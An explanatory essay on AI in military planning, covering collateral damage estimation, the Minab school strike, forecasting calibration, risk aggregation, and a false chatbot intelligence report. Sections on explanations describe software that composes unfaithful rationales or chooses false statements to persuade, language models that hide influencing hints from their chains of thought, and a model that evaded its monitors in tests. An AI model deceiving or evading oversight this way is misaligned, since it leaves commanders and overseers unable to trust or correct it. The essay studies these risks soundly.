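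casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, its fuze and what it affects. The analyst calculates separate totals for day, night and special events, and rounds up.

Suppose the strike on the fuel depot puts a quarter of the field hospital's 16,000 square feet in the hazard area, and the table gives ten people per 1,000 square feet. The instruction treats canvas tents as outdoor sites, which have a factor of 1.0, so the estimate is 4 × 10 × 1.0, or 40 casualties. For a solid building in the outer part of the area, the factor would be 0.25 and the estimate 10. If the hospital is missing from both the database and the imagery, the estimate is zero, even if the analyst follows every step correctly.

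The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out people walking or driving past, as well as secondary explosions, for which the instruction gives fuel tanks as an example. An estimate for a strike on a fuel depot therefore omits one of the most obvious dangers to the hospital. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged these limits and warned against ever presenting the result as a precise casualty count. They also noted that most incidents of collateral damage came from misidentified targets, an error made before the calculation began.

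### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials' figure of at least 175, and The Public's Radio reported at least 165. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, gives a figure of more than 150, including at least 123 children.

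The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. By 2016 a partition separated it from the base, according to an investigation cited by The Intercept (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. According to preliminary findings described by The New York Times, officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

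No collateral damage estimate for the strike is public, but under the 2015 method an analyst could have calculated one correctly and still missed the children. Analysts using the method count people in protected places around a military target, so if the database lists a school as a military building, its pupils are not counted. The density table has separate day and night figures for schools, but an analyst would use them only after recognising the building as a school. The method also requires an analyst without imagery less than 90 days old to present the additional risk to the commander. The imagery for Minab was reportedly seven years old, and public accounts do not establish whether anyone gave that warning.

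AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. According to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Pentagon had not released their report by mid-October. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to catch stale intelligence, which would be a case of automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Lawfare blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets rather than the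 use of AI in it.

On any of these accounts, software that assumed the database was correct could not have found the error without a second source, however careful its calculations. The Straits Times reported that some targeting experts hope for automated checks that would use public sites such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review.

### When a language model states the probability

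A language model asked for the chance that the opponent will escalate may answer "15 per cent". Unless the software connects the model to a simulation or a table, no separate calculation produces that number. The model generates it like any other text, from the prompt and from patterns it learned in training, so the figure depends on the prompt's content and wording.

Such figures can still be useful, and researchers test them against events. One test is calibration: events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about 10 per cent of the time. Suppose ten convoys set out and the enemy ambushes three. One forecaster gave every convoy a 30 per cent chance of ambush. Another gave five convoys a 60 per cent chance and the other five zero, and all three ambushes hit convoys in the first group. Both forecasters were perfectly calibrated, but only the second one's figures would help a commander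 decide which convoys to escort.

The Brier score captures this difference. To calculate it, one takes the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the squares:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The first forecaster scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 10, or 0.21, and the second scores (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) ÷ 10, or 0.12. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, a common reference point also used in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that better calibration does not necessarily improve the Brier score.

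A low Brier score can mean little when the event is rare. If one strike in 200 goes gravely wrong, a program that gives every strike a zero chance of going wrong scores 0.005, which looks almost perfect, even though the program never warns of anything. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares the models' forecasts with one that uses only the base rate.

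Models do fairly well at forecasting public events but have tended to do worse than the best alternatives. Among the 2024 results listed in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.096 on a standard benchmark where lower is better. The general public scored 0.121, and the best model without access to the crowd's forecasts scored 0.136. Those models are obsolete, but *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) found a similar gap on a newer set of 4,974 questions. The best model working alone scored 0.0946, against 0.0757 for a calibrated forecast from an external source. Combining the two gave a score of 0.0732, 3.35 per cent better than the external forecast alone, so the models did add some information. A secret war plan would have no outside forecast to combine with the model's.

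The results closest to security planning come from *Scalable Delphi* (2026), in which models estimated success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.1 had an overall Brier score of 0.129. This is the unpredictability of the events (0.163), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.006), minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones (0.040). The small penalty means the estimates were well calibrated. However, 95 per cent of the evaluations came from one benchmark, and success rates on a benchmark are much more regular than the reactions of an enemy government.

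In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), newer models did badly on a less familiar task, judging from evidence how probable a hypothesis was. Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3 all scored worse than they would have by always answering 50 per cent. Telling them to start from 50 per cent helped somewhat, and training that rewarded accurate probabilities helped much more. In an unfamiliar field, the trained models stayed calibrated but could no longer tell true hypotheses from false ones. If the same happened in military planning, a model's "20 per cent" might be right on average over many plans but no help in choosing between two of them.

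### Rejected plans have no outcomes

Forecasting benchmarks need questions with clear answers, and usually ones that can be answered soon, so that designers can score a model on thousands of events, many of which resemble earlier ones. Large military operations are rare, may take months to play out, and face opponents who adapt. Officials can also dispute for years whether a campaign succeeded or caused a crisis to escalate.

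A commander who chooses plan A never learns how plan B would have gone. If the summary gave A an 80 per cent chance of success and B 55 per cent, and A fails, the failure is compatible with the 80 per cent and gives no evidence about B's 55 per cent. Over many decisions, analysts can compare the stated chances of approved plans with their results, but if commanders approve only plans with a stated chance above 75 per cent, nobody can directly test the lower figures. The forecast can also change the outcome. A commander who reads that a daytime strike may cause 40 casualties may move it to the night, so a lower count the next morning does not mean that the estimate was wrong.

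Armed forces can test some of the smaller forecasts in a plan, such as whether a convoy will arrive on time or a bomb will hit its aimpoint. The results are known within hours, and one operation contains thousands of such events. Defense Daily quotes a similar argument about collateral damage estimates, that if they prove systematically too low in certain cases, recalibrating the process could correct them. A good record on convoy forecasts would still be weak evidence that forecasts of escalation are accurate. Armed forces can test larger forecasts against exercises and past wars, but a model's training data may include how those wars ended.

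### Four hundred small risks

Even well-calibrated figures for single strikes can mislead an official who has to approve all the strikes together. Suppose each of the plan's 400 strikes has a 0.5 per cent chance of a grave error, such as hitting an occupied school. An officer reviewing one strike might well accept that risk. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one grave error across all 400 strikes is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.995^400), and the expected number is two. To keep the chance for the whole operation down to 5 per cent, the risk per strike would have to be about 1 in 7,800.

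Strikes planned from the same database are unlikely to be independent. Suppose an operation has 400 strikes, each with an average 0.5 per cent risk of a grave error, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a large part of the database is out of date. The risk per strike might then be 4 per cent if the database is out of date and about 0.11 per cent if it is sound. The expected number of errors is still two, but the chance of at least one falls to about 42 per cent, from about 87 per cent if the strikes were independent. If the database is out of date, the expected number of errors is 16. In the extreme case where one cause makes all the strikes fail together, the chance of any error is only 0.5 per cent, but it would mean 400 errors at once.

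The approver needs at least the expected number of errors, the chance of one or more, and some idea of how bad the worst case could be. The risk per strike gives her only the first. It is also hard to verify, because even 598 strikes without a grave error would only just rule out a true rate above 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The 2015 instruction gives a facility with several aimpoints the highest of their ratings, so a target with aimpoints rated 2 Low, 3 Low and 4 Low is rated 4 Low. This rule cannot show how risk accumulates, and if applied to a whole operation, it would rate 400 low-risk strikes as low.

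### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Software that generates many plans and shows the approver the highest-scoring one will tend to overstate that plan's chances, even if its scores are right on average. Every score contains some error, and a plan is more likely to come first if the error raises its score. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose every candidate plan has a true 60 per cent chance of success, and the estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an approver shown the plan with the highest estimate would on average see 67 per cent if a staff had prepared three plans, 72 per cent with ten, and 86 per cent with 1,000. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, two of the tools generated about 300 options per problem.

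Searching through more plans can still help, because real plans differ in quality. If the true chances of success vary around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, going from three candidates to 1,000 raises the selected plan's true chance from about 61.5 to 66 per cent on average. Its displayed chance rises from about 68 to 89 per cent. The approver gets a slightly better plan, but the displayed figure overstates its chance by about 23 points instead of 6.5. This matters most when she is deciding whether to act at all, because the figure for doing nothing was not selected from 1,000 options and so is not inflated in the same way.

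Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score towards the average, and to move it further when the scores are noisier. In this example, four-fifths of the variation between scores is noise, so the software should keep only a fifth of each plan's lead over the average and report a score of 86 as about 65. But estimating how noisy the scores are is difficult without outcomes. Simulating the winner again with new random draws removes only the part of the error that came from chance. If the simulated air defences have a blind spot that the real ones lack, a search through 1,000 plans will favour those that fly through it, and they will do just as well in the second simulation.

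### What "low risk" can mean

A summary may express a probability as a word instead of a number, and readers interpret such words differently. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy thought it meant much better odds.

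American intelligence agencies now attach ranges to their terms. Their analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines seven levels:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5 per cent |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20 per cent |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45 per cent |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 per cent |
| Likely, probable | 55–80 per cent |
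| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95 per cent |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99 per cent |

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. "Low risk" does not fit on the directive's likelihood scale, because risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. An official may read "low risk" as a small chance of a disaster or a large chance of a minor loss.

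In collateral damage estimation, "low" has a technical meaning that depends on the level of the assessment. At the first three levels, a strike can be rated "low" when a person standing unprotected in the open at the edge of the hazard area has a just under 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. At the fifth level of the 2015 method, "low" meant that the estimated casualties did not exceed a cut-off that political or military leaders had set for the operation. A strike with an estimate of nine casualties was "low" under a cut-off of ten and "high" under a cut-off of five. A "high" strike needed approval from the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated that authority. The Pentagon has since removed the cut-off from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily.

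Even well-defined terms leave out information that an approver needs to combine risks. If ten independent mishaps are each "very unlikely", the chance of at least one is anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. The directive has no term for probabilities below 1 per cent, so a writer would probably use "almost no chance" for a strike with a 0.5 per cent risk of grave error and for one with a 0.005 per cent risk. Over 400 independent strikes, the chance of at least one grave error is 87 per cent at the first risk level and 2 per cent at the second.

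## Whether the stated reasons are the real reasons for the plan

The approver's page also gives reasons. In the invented plan, one line might read, "The fuel convoy takes the coast road, which is the safest way to reach the brigade in time." A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the plan. This line could be unfaithful even if the coast road is safe and the fuel arrives in time, because the software may have chosen the road for another reason, such as a note in its instructions that the general likes it. An approver who knows the real reason can tell when it no longer applies. One who wrongly believes the software weighed the threats on each road will expect it to pick another road when the enemy moves, and it may not.

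### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. Researchers often confused the two. In one design they discuss, a separate component learns from examples of people's reasons and then writes a reason for each of the model's decisions. Its text will probably sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model decided.

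An approver who reads an explanation can judge only whether it is plausible. Suppose two programs give the same reason for choosing the coast road. One compared the travel times and threats on every road, while the other followed the general's preference and composed the reason afterwards. The approver can't tell from the explanation which program she is using. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people who understood a model well enough to judge whether its explanations gave its real reasons would not need the explanations.

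Explanations that help officers catch more bad plans aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting would help users decide when to rely on the system but reveal nothing about how the system works.

In COA-GPT, the overview may have influenced the tasks that came after it, because a language model generates new text based partly on what it has already written. But Goecks and Waytowich asked the model to justify the plan, and a justification can differ from an account of what led to the plan.

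### Asking a planner for the alternative

Older planning software provides a more reliable basis for explanations because it works from a formal description that people can inspect, written in a language such as PDDL. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, if possible the most efficient one.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first studied what people want to know about such plans. They showed 15 participants videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. About 90 per cent of all the questions were contrastive, meaning that participants asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. Most often, they asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

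The software answers a contrastive question by planning again. Suppose the approver asks why the convoy takes the coast road rather than the valley road. The software adds her alternative to the problem description as a constraint (the convoy must use the valley road), solves the altered problem with the same planner and shows the two plans side by side. She might learn that engineers would have to clear mines from the valley road, so the fuel would arrive after nine hours instead of seven. She can keep adding constraints, for instance that the engineers stay where they are, until she accepts a plan or decides her own idea is better.

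The alternative is a plan, so a validator such as VAL can check it step by step, which nobody can do with a paragraph of reasons. But the comparison depends on the quality of the software's data, and it does not show how the planner chose the coast road. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot directly answer questions about the planning process. This matters little with a planner that guarantees the fastest plan, because it would have ruled out any slower road. A planner that stops at the first workable plan may never have considered the valley road, in which case the software produced the justification only afterwards. The alternative may even be the better plan.

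### Correcting the commander's picture

An approver can also find a plan puzzling because she and the software have different information. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) that the software look for the smallest change to the person's understanding of the problem that would make its plan the best one according to that understanding.

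Formally, a picture consists of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. Let S be the software's picture and K the commander's. C(π, S) is the cost of plan π in picture S, and C*(S) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that picture. The software's plan is the cheapest in its own picture but not in hers:

C(π, S) = C*(S), but C(π, K) > C*(K)

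An explanation is a set of changes that turns K into a new picture K′ in which the plan is closer to optimal. It is complete if the plan is optimal in K′, meaning C(π, K′) = C*(K′), and minimally complete if no smaller set of changes achieves this.

In the fuel convoy example, routes are compared by the hours they require. The commander knows of three roads. The valley road takes three hours and the ridge road four, and both start at the same bridge. The coast road avoids the bridge and takes seven. The software has two reports that she has not seen, one that the enemy has mined the valley road and one that a landslide has closed the ridge road. Clearing the mines would take six hours.

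| What the commander hears | Valley road | Ridge road | Coast road | Quickest in her picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours | Valley |
| The valley road is mined | 9 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours | Ridge |
| The valley road is mined and the ridge road is closed | 9 hours | Impossible | 7 hours | Coast |
| The bridge is down (false) | Impossible | Impossible | 7 hours | Coast |

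Neither report is enough alone, so the minimally complete explanation contains both.

A minimal explanation may omit information that the commander lacks but doesn't need in order to see why the plan is best. Suppose engineers have opened a forest track that takes five hours, but its surface can't bear loaded fuel trucks. If the commander later hears about the track but not its surface, the coast road will look like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also defined monotonic explanations, which stay complete whatever else the person learns from the software's information. In this example, a monotonic explanation would have to include the weak surface as a third item.

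No people took part in their tests. They created the "human" picture by randomly deleting parts of the action descriptions. In two of the three domains, they made ten deletions, and the shortest complete explanations had only one to three items. In the third, a logistics domain, they made five deletions, and the shortest complete explanations had four or five items. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences between the pictures and almost two hours with ten, because each added difference doubles the number of possible combinations.

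The method assumes that the software has an accurate model of the commander's beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues supplied that model themselves, but a real system would have to infer it. The "best" plan is also only the one with the lowest total on whatever measure the designer chose. If the coast road runs past a refugee camp and the software counts only hours, even a complete explanation need not mention the camp. The explanation also brings the commander's beliefs closer to the software's model, rather than the reverse. If the report of mines is wrong, the explanation replaces her correct belief with a false one, unless she objects and someone corrects the software.

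### A false explanation can be shorter

An explanation can meet the condition for completeness, C(π, K′) = C*(K′), even if its changes are false. Chakraborti and colleagues added a separate rule that every change must agree with the planner's own information, noting that the planner could otherwise produce explanations that contradict that information.

The last row of the table shows how this could happen. If the commander hears that the bridge is down, she will believe that both short roads are impassable and that the coast road is the quickest. This one false statement can replace two true ones, so a program that looks for the smallest change to her beliefs, and may use any statement at all, will choose it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, gave a similar example from a search-and-rescue mission, where a rescuer could either list several heaps of rubble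 or claim that a single door was blocked.

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati removed the software's picture from the definition and called the result a persuasion process. The software starts with a plan and the person's picture, then searches for a changed picture in which that plan is best, so the plan no longer has to be good even according to the software's own information.

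Finding such lies takes more computation than finding a true explanation. If the two pictures differ in ten facts, a search for a true explanation has at most 1,024 combinations. A search that allows lies can alter any fact, so if each picture contains 1,000 facts, there are about 2 to the power of 2,000 combinations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also stressed that, apart from the omissions that come with minimal explanations, a designer would have to program this kind of deception explicitly. This is less reassuring if a language model writes the rationale, because it has no built-in rule that limits it to true statements.

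Even omissions can undermine consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compared the problem with medicine and cited a court ruling against a surgeon who had not told a patient about a 1 to 2 per cent chance of paralysis.

In a survey published in a 2019 paper, 147 people were divided over whether a useful lie to a teammate was acceptable. Support was much stronger for giving an accurate reason that had played no part in the planning. Among those who imagined explaining their route to a human teammate this way, more than half approved and 15 per cent objected. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on explainable planning, notes that one could call such explanations a form of lie.

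### Hints that language models do not mention

Many language models now write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer, and an official might hope to find the real reasons for a plan there. To test whether the real reasons appear there, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. If a hint changes 200 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 50 of them, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent.

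*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that they influenced models whose chain of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into questions from two academic tests and gave them to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long and careful-looking rationale is not a sign that the stated reasons are the real ones.

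Young ran the same kind of test on 12 openly available models, most of them newer. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before. A planning system that revises its own earlier draft would be in a similar position. The figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

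The answers disclosed much less than the chains of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked" in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a keyword, although 93 per cent of its chains of thought did. Models were more likely to disclose that they had followed a professor than that they had used information they were not supposed to have.

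Keyword counts are a crude measure here because the list included "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to any influence. Part of the gap between the chains of thought and the final answers may therefore exist because the chains of thought are longer. Even so, an official who reads only the final answer seems likely to miss many of the influences mentioned in the chain of thought.

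Asking a model afterwards why it chose a plan may not reveal the real reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a reason into models' chains of thought, which reliably changed their answers. The researchers then asked the models 30,000 times why they had left a certain item off a list. As the title indicates, the models tended not to give the inserted reason.

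### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can be useful even if it isn't a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Researchers call it monitorable if a person or program can detect a certain kind of behaviour by reading it, such as following a hint or cheating in a test.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found cases where the evidence for faithfulness and the evidence for monitorability differed. When a hint from an authority changed some answers, a monitor could tell which ones had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact cause. In a study of security vulnerabilities, the internal evidence was better, but a monitor with access to the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

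Commanders who want plans quickly may also want models that reason briefly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured how training models to reason briefly affects their chains of thought. The paper tests faithfulness by how well a chain of thought predicts the model's answers to related questions, and the training usually made these predictions worse. The models still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before. Some methods shortened the chain of thought by 40 to 65 per cent without making it less faithful.

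In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models (model card, quoted in The Stack). According to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations and means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI also found that such models could evade its monitors, though largely in tests where it had told the model to do so. It suggested that this risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, and said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

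Astra uses a "looped" architecture, which passes information through the same internal layers several times, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps.

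### Summaries of the reasoning

Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the chain of thought. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both give developers such summaries, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes them. In a small comparison on mathematics problems, the full reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary, and one summary covered only the formatting of the answer.

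A summary of a model's chain of thought can fail in the same ways as a summary of a plan, but the approver can't check it because she doesn't have the original. Suppose a general's preference decided the route, and the chain of thought mentions this 88 per cent of the time, about the rate at which Young found keywords in chains of thought. If the summary keeps half of those mentions, she will see the real reason in 44 per cent of cases. The half is an invented figure, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often summaries keep the factor that decided an answer. An armed force could require its supplier to hand over the full text. The approver would have no time to read it, but her staff could search it for the general's name.

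### Why explanations are still useful

An explanation can help an officer catch a false premise even if it doesn't reflect how the software chose the plan. If the stated reason for taking the coast road is that the ridge road is closed, an officer who drove along the ridge that morning can object, whether or not the closure influenced the software. If he received only an order to take the coast road, he would have no stated reason to check.

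The staff can also test an explanation by changing the software's inputs. If the plan avoids the valley road because of mines, deleting the mines from the data should change the route. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one run is not enough. If the plan uses the coast road in 19 of 20 runs with the mines in the data and in 18 of 20 without them, the mines probably had little influence. The staff can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the general's preference or the order in which the roads are listed, and see whether the route stays the same.

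*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check of this kind must be able to refute the explanation. It cites research on explanation methods that gave the same output after the model's learned weights were replaced with random ones, and so explained nothing about the model. Changing one input at a time can mislead when any one of several reasons would be enough to justify the plan. If the valley road were both mined and flooded, deleting only the mines from the input would leave the plan unchanged, although they would still be a good reason to avoid the road. Testing pairs of facts helps, and although 20 facts form 190 pairs, software that plans in seconds could run those tests, preferably before a crisis and on many plans. The tests would then show how often the explanations pass instead of giving a single verdict, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's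 view that faithfulness is a matter of degree and can differ between tasks. For example, a system's explanations might be fairly faithful for routes but poor for targets.

A chain of thought may be more faithful when the model cannot do the task without it, because the written steps then help produce the answer, as they do when a person multiplies two large numbers on paper. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes reasoning text that takes part in the computation from text that mainly rationalizes the result. The hint experiments may understate how faithful a chain of thought would be for a large plan, because a model can copy a professor's answer without written steps but probably needs them to schedule 4,000 tasks. Training may also improve faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports promising results from training models so that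 the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning.

A model might write out every departure time because it needs them and still omit why it chose one workable route over another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

Designers can also limit the language model to translation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model turns a question into a formal program and ordinary software computes the answer, so the program is guaranteed to be what produced the answer. For a military plan, the model could translate the commander's intent into PDDL, a formal planning language, and a classical planner could choose the routes. An officer who asked "Why not the valley road?" could run the planner again with that road, but would still have to check the translation. Young also notes that the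 method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be put into symbols. A planner can calculate how many hours a convoy needs, but it is much harder to express in PDDL whether a neighbouring state would treat the convoy as a provocation.

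## How officials respond to what they are shown

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that an analyst had produced the document with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Like officials approving an automated military plan, those who read the document had to decide whether to act on a short text that software had helped to write.

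### The false report on a Chinese ship

Ynetnews, retelling CNN's story, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard official intelligence report, then circulated it. Shortly before the boarding was due, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

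The story relies on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war."

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed how the report was checked before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. The department has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and a defence official later told The Daily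 Beast, in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

The second use of AI, which put the chatbot's answer into the standard report format, added no evidence but probably did the most to make officials believe the claim. Anyone who saw the answer on the analyst's screen could tell where it came from, but in the standard format it looked like a document that decision-makers usually trust. That trust made sense when a person had to gather and weigh the evidence before writing such a report. Software can now produce the format without that work. Officials reportedly learned that a chatbot had been used only when they examined the intelligence, which suggests that the report did not make this obvious.

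Officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence. Rereading the report would probably not have revealed it, and neither would comparing the report with the chatbot's answer, which it may have summarized accurately. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with finding the error, but other outlets mention only officials, so it isn't clear who made the check or why.

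They were checking a single ship, and the possible consequences were alarming enough to justify a delay. An official with 400 strikes to approve would need 200 hours to give each one half an hour of the same scrutiny. It is also hard to know how often such checks fail, because the public hears of a near miss only after someone catches the error. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case.

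### Calls for an investigation

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology puts analysts under more pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it.

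Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to ask for investigations by the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs. According to Gulf News, they cited the ship and the Minab school strike, and asked whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. They also wanted standards that would ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No human staff meets that standard, but it would require the check to happen before publication. In the case of the ship, the check came when the aircraft were reportedly in the air.

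No inspector general appears to have publicly announced an investigation in response. A February 2026 evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General covered how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, but that report is classified and predates both events.

The Government Accountability Office's report of October 2026 gives a wider view, although it covers only ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. According to NPR, six of the ten officials questioned said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. This could reflect good practice, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them. Most projects had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and some were at an early stage. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are set out in a memo and are not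 binding instructions.

Officials told the auditors that they could apply the tenets better with more access to people who knew them. But most posts in the responsible office were still empty in February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill them. The Pentagon agreed to the auditors' two recommendations, to address the understaffing and to define the oversight body's duties and meetings more clearly, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

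### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied it with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be reliable. They did worse on the monitoring task than participants without the aid.

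For someone reading a summary, omissions are more dangerous than false statements. An approver may notice that a stated fact looks wrong, but if the summary leaves out a field hospital, nothing in it will alert her to the hospital. The experiment suggests that she may also look less carefully for such things than she would without the summary.

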